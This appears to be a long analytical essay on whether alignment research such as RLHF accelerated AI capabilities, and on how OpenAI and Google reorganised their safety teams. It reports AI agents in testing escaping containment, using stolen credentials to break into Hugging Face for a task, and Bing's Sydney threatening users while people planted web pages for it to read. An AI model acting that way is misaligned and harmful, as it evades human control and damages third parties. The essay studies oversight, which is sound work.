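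Ngo also argues that "harmless" mostly meant politically acceptable, since the examples in Anthropic's papers include gender bias and opinions on gay marriage. This account is incomplete, because the testers for the RLHF paper also asked for help with crimes.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was not very important commercially, since imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused", because RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

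Christiano listed other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, while earlier models had been tools for software developers. ChatGPT was also far easier to access, and its underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3 without the public noticing. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka doubted that anyone could have written good enough examples. He thought RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

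OpenAI happened to have released two models that came close to providing a test of RLHF's effect. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between them that showed real but modest gains. One reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had used the older model for dialogue, including a few small Turing tests, and found it unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day of its release. Other readers pointed out that the newer model may also have had better data or other improvements, so the comparison can't isolate RLHF. The older model also depended on human feedback, because people had chosen the answers it imitated.

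Readers also brought up Character.AI, whose chatbots played fictional characters. Users liked it, and its developers seemed to have relied on prompts and imitation of dialogue, but nobody in the discussion knew whether they had also used RLHF.

Ngo sides with Habryka, partly because of InstructGPT's success, but that evidence is weaker than he first claimed. Besides the mistake about which model InstructGPT had beaten, the result was probably inflated, according to the researcher Beth Barnes, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same sort of people who then judged it. Ngo at first replied that this did not change his point much, but when a reader pressed him, he agreed that it could bring the figure "a long way down". He still finds it suspicious that Christiano helped develop a method with such large published effects and then left those effects out of his assessment.

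### The Bing chatbot as evidence

In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which was based on an OpenAI model and called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some users. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. If so, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Ngo uses the episode to make the same point, but states as fact that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

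Habryka was more careful, and said that his information was a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. A second commenter accepted the guess but blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, Google's chatbot of early 2022, had not, even without RLHF. Habryka thought bad data was a plausible explanation but doubted it, and offered to bet that Microsoft could not solve the problem with more imitation training alone. Gwern added that Sydney could search the web and that users were planting pages for it to find, so it faced attacks that ordinary comparisons of models do not include.

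Sydney is therefore poor evidence about RLHF, but it does suggest how both sides could be partly right. One commenter guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but prevents many of its bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how bad its worst answers are. If so, RLHF could greatly affect when a chatbot launches even if it makes very little difference in an average comparison.

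### Who else would have done it, and how soon

Even if RLHF did matter, the time lost depends on how soon others would have used it. Christiano thought somebody certainly would have. For ChatGPT, he thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success.

Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman cared about safety too. Habryka believed Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted that, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka asked for an example of an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano. He knew of only one other capability-focused lab that had set up RLHF, Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

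He had overlooked Sparrow, but it supports his case because Irving, who led it, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Ngo's argument centres on this. In 2022, all three leading labs had a chatbot trained with RLHF, and people who considered their work alignment were deeply involved in each, so the "someone else" was usually a former colleague.

This is good evidence that alignment researchers developed the method first. It is weaker evidence of how far behind everyone else was, because once three labs had the method, nobody needed to invent it separately. Google built a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, without RLHF. Christiano's general argument also still has some force. As models became more useful, more people had a reason to try the obvious step of training them on what users liked.

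Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano objected at first, but was happy to accept the estimate once he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside large companies. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it.

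They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AGI. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, and because he gave some weight to the chance of a much more serious race. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote added much later, Christiano put the effect of all his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

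Neither had a model of how investment turns into progress, so their estimates are informed guesses by two people who had already taken sides. The estimates are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka worried less about the number of weeks lost than about Microsoft and Google joining the race. He considered them less careful than the existing AGI labs and thought they would make regulation harder. Christiano agreed that the entry of more people might matter more than the dates.

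Christiano also conceded that he had been wrong to expect debate and related methods to start working on fairly small models. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF did not succeed until models were much larger, so alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on problems that small models could help with. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

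### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which does the kind of work Ngo would like people to give up. In his reply to *What just happened?*, Marks says that he agreed with Christiano's decisions and would have made the same ones. He agrees that he should change course if those decisions made things worse, but he isn't convinced that they did.

Ngo had blamed Christiano for developing RLHF when Christiano's theoretical hopes lay in other methods. Marks's first objection is that skipping the simple method would have been bad research. If a model trained through debate does well, the debate may have helped, or the model may merely have benefited from the human judgements that came with it. Nobody can tell which without results from plain RLHF. Marks adds that a researcher who studies either alignment or capability soon runs into questions about the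 other, and that avoiding those questions or answering them in secret weakens the research.

Marks then argues that alignment progress will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and even a method aimed at deeper problems will probably make present models behave better, which customers will pay for. He is therefore not surprised that alignment work has sped up capability progress, and he considers this "far from decisive". He also thinks people forget how much companies earn from intelligence alone, since a very clever model is valuable even if it isn't very well aligned.

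Marks's main complaint about Ngo's history is that it leaves out the benefits of safety work. Today's AIs could do a lot of damage, he says, but mostly don't, largely because they refrain. They write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, which other designs might not have done. They are also somewhat useful for tasks without a checkable answer, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks thinks that safety work improved many of these things, and that Ngo treats the benefit as close to zero without arguing for it. He does concede that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in hindsight.

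Ngo answered that he does not want to forbid any questions. He is glad that people investigated puzzles about how neural networks learn, even where the results were useful for capability. He objects to research that tests only whether a method works, because the result teaches so little. He does not believe anyone can reliably draw up the missing ledger. He agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but he attributes most of that to luck and warns against taking it as proof that the strategy was good.

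He compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each government had a fairly sensible reason to arm and the result was a catastrophe. Marks thought this applied to people trying to help their favourite company win, but not obviously to a medic, or to an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians while knowing that this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison to the engineer and extended it. He imagined a movement in 1905 to prevent a great war, whose leading members leave to build more accurate weapons. The weapons are so good that they attract new military spending, and the movement's younger members come to see weapons design as the normal way to work for peace. By then, Ngo says, the movement can no longer tell who is trying to prevent a war and who is making excuses.

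Marks suggested judging his own work by whether he would be happy for every developer to have the results, and usually he would. But he admitted that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and colleagues would object to giving it away. He also accepted that people with no particular interest in safety could take over much of the alignment work on products. If so, the argument that someone else would do this work anyway discounts its benefits as much as its harms.

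Marks is right that listing only the costs can't show that the work was a mistake. But some of the benefits he lists come from the same events as the costs. If safety researchers deserve credit for the readable reasoning of language models because they helped make those models the dominant design, they are also responsible for speeding up their development. If language models would have become dominant anyway, the researchers deserve neither the credit nor the blame. Another commenter accused people who defend faster progress of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they count the good effects as their own doing and treat the bad ones as inevitable. It would be just as wrong to blame researchers for the bad effects and treat the good ones as inevitable.

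### What restraint cost and whether it delayed anything

Some researchers withheld their work, and Ngo praises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for keeping its research private by default. One drawback was scientific, since outsiders could not criticise or build on work they never saw. Nobody knows what the policy delayed. The institute's theory was very different from the methods labs were using, so keeping it private may have made no difference to the labs.

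Chain-of-thought prompting is a better test, because it turned out to be so useful. As Ngo understands it, Janus, an independent researcher, knew of the technique more than a year before it became common and kept fairly quiet for fear of speeding up AI. The former colleague of Schulman's who had objected to WebGPT says he also urged EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, not to publicise it. Conjecture argues in its essay that the delay slowed progress considerably. The former colleague, though, can't tell whether the silence had any effect and might not argue for it again.

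Jan Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems was the Prague group that kept quiet in 2023 about giving language models room to think. Kulveit thinks that if the group had explored what existing models could do with better tools, it would probably have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. He complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Another reader made the related point that outsiders can't distinguish a researcher who turned down a lab job from one no lab would have hired.

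One suggestion was that researchers publish a hash, or coded fingerprint, of an idea and reveal the idea itself after someone else had found it. A reader who had considered doing this with his own ideas thought it was too much trouble, because proving he had a good version would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Another reader guessed that having an idea is only a small part of making it work. If that is right, keeping an idea secret delays the field less than its owner thinks.

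The largest case is Claude. Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it for fear of accelerating the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. A commenter who had heard the same from others still wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake.

If the account is correct, Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by, at most, the time between Claude being ready and OpenAI launching ChatGPT. Anthropic could hold back only its own model, and the race began when a competitor released a similar one. Anthropic may have given up a lot by waiting. The commenter thinks Claude could have become the chatbot that everybody's grandmother uses, giving Anthropic the public influence that went to OpenAI, and calls the decision one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety. Whether that outcome would have been better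 depends on what Anthropic would have done with the influence.

### Reading motives from the record

Ngo wanted to contrast these outsiders with Amodei. He wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. That paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and it convinced many academics that AGI was plausible. But one commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

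Ngo had no inside information. He had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's roles as team leader and senior author of the paper. Ngo withdrew the claim, though he still found it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes and suspected that the source had been too kind. The essay still contains an earlier passage that treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei had no coherent plan.

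The mistake is small, but most of Ngo's case about motives depends on similar inferences. His essay's main claim is that alignment researchers deceived themselves about their motives, and the public record seldom shows such self-deception. One reader pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation that works on alignment theory, which is hard to explain if they wanted prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a famous lab bring most of the available prestige, so leaving is not very surprising. But if the pursuit of prestige can explain both staying and leaving, neither choice gives much support to that explanation. Another reader remarked that Ngo has gained considerable status by criticising the labs. Ngo says that the money and reputation he gained from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him.

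Reactions from the time are better evidence, and one surprised Ngo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the labs' harshest critics, had publicly praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on RLHF, in which a model learned to summarise texts. Yudkowsky said he liked it because the team had foreseen that too much training against human preferences would go wrong, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

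Ngo still wants the field to treat any appeal to what would have happened otherwise as an excuse, unless the person making it has shown real integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A reader objected that such a strict rule would exclude a lot of good work along with the bad, since almost every plan depends on some judgement about what would otherwise happen. Ngo's other proposal is easier to accept. He wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs their plans depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false or when they change their minds. Ngo argues that if Amodei had openly discussed an intention to keep Anthropic from advancing capability, its employees and the alignment community could have responded properly when the company began to push the frontier.

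## How labs organise safety work, from company records and staff accounts

Managers helped decide what the alignment researchers who helped build the first chatbots worked on. They set the researchers' budgets, chose which results went into products and picked the launch dates. Company announcements, leaked memos and the accounts of former staff reveal some of those decisions, so they are the main evidence on whether a lab's structure makes safety work advance capabilities. OpenAI's record is the fullest, because the company has often reorganised its safety teams and many departing staff have talked to reporters.

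### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team under Sutskever and Leike that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The two argued that RLHF would not be enough because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then give it vast amounts of computing power to work on the remaining problems. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour in its models and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

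Even this plan mixed alignment with capability, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. But it aimed at alignment in the strict sense, meaning methods that still work on systems more capable than people. OpenAI described it as an addition to the safety work on products such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that nobody ever told the team how to count it. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or a percent or two a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

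The pledge also referred to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, which would look small a few years later. If a lab's computing power triples every year and the team gets 5% of the 2023 amount each year, its share of the current total falls from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. Even 20% of the 2023 amount each year would be only 0.7% of the total in the fourth year. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem, not to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted a good deal of work done elsewhere in the company.

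Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received far less through the ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Between revisions, managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2% and reported that it was on the oldest hardware.

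A share of that size fits the most lenient reading of the pledge, in which most of the computing power would have arrived in the fourth year. The team ended before anyone could see whether it would. But the lenient reading doesn't explain why managers kept refusing requests from a team so far below its promised share, so the refusals are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the percentage is.

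Most of the people who spoke to Kahn said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the rest of the board to fire Altman. Altman came back and Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. But one source said the shortage had been there from the start. On either account, Superalignment was formally separate, with its own leaders and mission, but every extra chip had to come from the executives who also ran the research it was competing with.

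Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered Leike's public criticism of the company's safety culture. Altman and Brockman answered that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They emphasised testing the models then in development much more than theories about how to make later ones safe. The end of Superalignment therefore changed what the company meant by safety work as well as who did it.

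### Readiness and mission

OpenAI next split up its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work passed to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. In his farewell he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He also gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

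A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July. According to Gizmodo, the team seems to have been Superalignment's successor. If so, OpenAI has closed its alignment group twice.

The name of OpenAI's disbanded mission alignment team may mislead. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team existed to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical-sounding description from OpenAI, which said the team worked to keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. If the first description is closer, the company lost an internal advocate for its mission but very little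 alignment research. A critic who counts the closure as lost alignment work is then relying on the label, as is a company that counts a reasoning gain as safety.

### The merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His teams worked on aligning the company's models and testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving. In a memo obtained by Zeff (2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*), chief research officer Mark Chen announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Her title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, replaced Heidecke as interim head, under Glaese.

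Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was reorganising because it was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He added in a statement that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. The reorganisation came the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its best model yet at programming on its own. OpenAI said the model also misbehaved in worrying ways that earlier models had not.

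Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI has put safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. The company may have reversed the first change, or the change may not have achieved what OpenAI wanted. The merger put the safety teams under Glaese, who was already in charge of alignment and knew their subject, so the new job title may be less significant than it seems. It is less clear what happens when a safety finding threatens a launch date, because the same person now has to answer for both.

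Two explanations compete with the idea that OpenAI was downgrading safety. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said the summer's departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Those who left included sales and operations executives as well as the heads of safety and ethics. Gizmodo suggests that a young industry may still be learning where in the process safety checks belong. It finds no direct evidence for the less generous reading of Heidecke's exit, that talk of coordination is cover for cutting safety procedures to ship products faster.

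### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, held the post until July 2024, when the company gave him a different role in its research organisation, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The new role was in AI reasoning, and his move is the clearest case in the record of someone going from safety to capability work. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

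His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not announce the change. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Sandhini Agarwal would chair it for a year before someone else took over. In February 2026 the company made Dylan Scandinaro head of Preparedness.

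In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report was newsworthy because, some weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) covered the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and added OpenAI's response a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

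Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks. According to all the reports, the work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Since OpenAI had described something similar sixteen months earlier, part of the disagreement may be about what to call it.

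Constantin argues that no single team looks at all the risks together any more, though OpenAI could reply that Jain does. The Hugging Face break-in suggests why this matters, because it involved several kinds of risk. The agents had the skill to use stolen credentials, the test environment failed to contain them, and they did it all to get information for a task somebody had set them. A cybersecurity lead would naturally study the first of these and an alignment researcher the last. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman defended the change by saying it would integrate safety and security more deeply with research and model development. That may well help each specialist, but it does less to address risks that span several specialisms.

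### Google moved its team the other way

Google has tried both arrangements in just over two years. In the spring of 2024, it moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. It moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety department, where it said it was investing more in testing.

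In August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, out of the lab and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises her report, says that the unit tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that they would become worse at detecting threats.

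The move was part of a wider change. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence as Hassabis stepped down as chief executive without a successor.

Critics of OpenAI feared that safety staff would be too close to the people who build models, while Google's own staff feared being too far from them. Both fears can be justified, because a safety team needs to see a model while there is still time to change it, and it also needs a boss who loses nothing by listening. A move can help with one of these needs and hurt the other. Google's team moved away from the model builders but did not gain independence from the company's interests, because its new department lobbies for Google and has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result. Google's staff thought the move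 left the team worse off on both needs.

### The case for joining the teams and the case for keeping them apart

The argument for integration starts with timing. A safety team that first sees a model after training can test it, add a filter or ask for a delay, but by then the company has paid for the training and promised the launch. A team involved from the start can influence the training data and rewards while they are cheaper to change, which may prevent a problem that a filter would only hide. It also learns sooner what the next model will be able to do.

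Another benefit is influence over colleagues. Replying to Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), one reader argued that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so having many worried people in a lab will make the others worry more. He thought a worried engineer on a capability team might even do more good than a safety researcher, whose warnings colleagues expect and can easily discount. The engineer may also know about projects that the safety department never hears of. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, defended recommending jobs at the labs and said that even some jobs outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers.

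Ellen thinks that safety researchers shouldn't work at the labs. Managers can order them to do research they never signed up for, and they must obey or lose their jobs. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and a safety researcher's findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A serious-looking safety team also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

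Moving safety staff into a separate division would mainly help with the first complaint, orders from above, and only if the division had its own budget and a manager outside the product race. Superalignment had neither after Sutskever left. The other complaints would remain, since a separate division could still invent a technique that sells and the company could still advertise it. Spaceflight and nuclear power have much longer experience with safety staff who have this kind of independence.

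Ellen's opponents also lack some evidence. Their argument depends on worried employees changing what the company does, and it would be stronger with a list of launches that such employees had delayed. OpenAI's board committee on safety shows how quickly people can lose influence. The company created it in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and its original members included Altman and five senior staff. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of those five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs. Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and board member from outside the company, had become chair. The committee appears more independent as a result, but it also lost people with inside knowledge of the models.

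### Counting safety work

Some critics of the labs measure safety work by staff numbers or computing power rather than by team structure. The published figures cover quite different kinds of work.

| Group or measure | Figure | What it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | About 25 people | Research on aligning AI smarter than people |
| OpenAI staff on AGI safety, 2024 | From about 30 to about 16 | Whatever Kokotajlo judged relevant to AGI |
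| Mission Alignment, early 2026 | 7 people | Promoting the company's mission |
| DeepMind's responsibility unit, 2026 | About 90 people | Tests for weapons risks, and chatbots' effects on users |
| Superalignment's computing power | 1–2%, against a pledge of 20% | Computing by that team only |

The second row is an estimate by Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and later co-wrote the proposal to delay superintelligence. He told Fortune (2024) that there had been no coordinated walkout, only "people sort of individually giving up". He made the estimate four months after leaving, and it depends on how he counted former members of Superalignment, because a researcher who moved to another team in May might have continued the same work or dropped it.

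If the fall was real, it lengthened the time needed to solve alignment only if the people who left stopped working on it or did less useful work elsewhere. In Soares's toy model, 30 people need 30 years for the parallel part of alignment, so 16 people would need about twice as long. But that calculation assumes that only OpenAI's researchers work on alignment, and a researcher who leaves one lab can carry on at another. Schulman, for example, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to a start-up that Murati had founded.

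How Google's responsibility unit compares with Superalignment depends heavily on the definition of safety. If safety means any work meant to reduce harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, all 90 people in the responsibility unit count, and the unit was more than three times as large as Superalignment. If it means only alignment, strictly defined, all of Superalignment counts but most of the 90 probably don't. Neither number includes everyone who worked on safety at that company.

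A small share of computing power can have a large effect on safety or capability, as InstructGPT showed, so computing power is also an imperfect measure, though it looks more objective. Alignment theory needs hardly any. The shortage was more serious for Superalignment because its plan relied on large experiments, and Kahn reports that the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

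Time spent on testing may be more informative than either. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices remained very rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were unfair. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had released Deep Research weeks before the safety report that described Deep Research as a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with the new version of the company's risk policy but noticed that it had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a determined misuser might get out of the models.

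### What former staff say

Leike was well placed to judge the shortage of chips he complained about in 2024, because he led the team that was short of them. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that its research was getting harder to do. He also had an interest in complaining, since any team leader wants a larger budget. Kahn's other sources make his account more credible, though all of them were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised it in public, or even mentioned the agreement. Altman said that he hadn't known about that clause, that the company had never used it, and that he would have it changed.

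Terms like these distort the record in both directions. They kept some critics quiet, so there may have been more discontent than anyone reported. They also pushed other critics towards anonymity, where they could exaggerate with little risk. People who leave in protest are not a fair sample of the staff either, because someone who thinks the merger improved safety work has little reason to talk to a reporter.

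One former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to learn what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was responsible. If that is typical, even a sincere resignation letter can give only a partial view of the company.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to judge. The company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies giving a different explanation. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

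Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI had brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

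Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated the three as it would have treated anyone else. The case shows a weakness in relying on staff to bring in outside scrutiny. The three had to share information with people outside the company to do their work, and OpenAI decided afterwards how much was too much. They also said the way OpenAI talked about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

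Almost all of this testimony is about neglect of safety work. Leike wanted more chips, Brundage wanted to publish more, and Kokotajlo lost trust in the leadership. They describe a company that gave too little to safety, and their accounts would be just as serious if no safety technique had ever made a model more capable. The exception is Irving, who said that lab safety work also speeds up the whole field. His admission is more believable because he was not complaining about his employers.

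### Whether a merger speeds up AI

Merging safety and capability teams changes who reports to whom, but it would bring dangerous AI closer only if it also gave capability work more people, ideas or computing power, or led to earlier model releases.

The Superalignment pledge allows a rough estimate for computing power. Suppose that OpenAI would otherwise have given safety a full 20%, that it gave 1.5%, and that capability work got the whole difference. Capability work then had 98.5/80, or 1.23 times, the computing power it would have had. If a lab's computing power triples every year, the extra amount puts it ahead by

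ln(98.5/80) / ln 3 ≈ 0.19 years

which is about ten weeks. If the pledge meant 5% a year, the lead is about 12 days. Both figures are generous to the critics. They cover only the first year, when the promised share was largest, and they assume that none of the spare chips went to serving customers. They also treat a lead in computing power as an equal lead in progress, and apply to one lab among several. And the shortage came from a budget decision about a team that was formally separate, so it is no evidence that mixing the teams was to blame.

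Less testing can bring a release forward without making any model more capable. If a lab cuts its tests from eight weeks to one, every model comes out seven weeks sooner, including the first dangerous one. The loss stays at seven weeks if the lab starts training each new model without waiting for the last one to launch. If it waits for revenue or user data from each launch, the loss grows by seven weeks per generation, reaching 35 weeks after five. But the danger may begin before launch, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

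Faster progress may also lead labs to merge their teams. Chen's memo describes the merger as a response to faster training and shorter release cycles. If that is accurate, labs that speed up will tend to merge their teams, and merged teams will be correlated with fast progress even if merging contributes nothing to it. Comparing labs that reorganised with similar labs that did not would help separate the two effects. This is hard because there are only a few frontier labs, they copy one another's methods, and Google's latest move is too recent to have had much effect on its models.

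OpenAI also slowed down soon after the merger. In August 2026 it said that it had paused training for two weeks following the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Training can therefore stop at a lab where safety staff work inside a research department. But this pause followed a break-in at another company, so it is weak evidence that safety staff could stop training based on a warning.

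The worry that OpenAI's reorganisations delay alignment is better supported than the worry that they speed up capabilities. Suppose a merged department moves ten researchers from long-term alignment to checking next month's model. The model is no more capable than before, and it may well be safer. But if nobody else takes up the researchers' earlier work, alignment takes longer to solve, and the time margin shrinks even though capabilities advance no faster. OpenAI could show whether this has happened by publishing what the former members of its disbanded teams went on to do.

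## What other industries show about independent safety staff

Older industries offer better evidence on safety staff than AI labs do, because official investigators have read internal documents and questioned managers after disasters. In spaceflight, nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation, people responsible for safety depended on someone who had a schedule to keep, revenue to collect or an industry to promote. The usual remedy was to separate safety work from those other goals, with mixed results.

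### NASA's safety staff and the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

Each NASA centre had a safety organisation, and the shuttle programme bought services from it. The programme's budget therefore determined how much safety work it got, and the safety staff depended for their pay on the people they were supposed to check. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities before each launch. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for overall safety and had one person on the safety staff.

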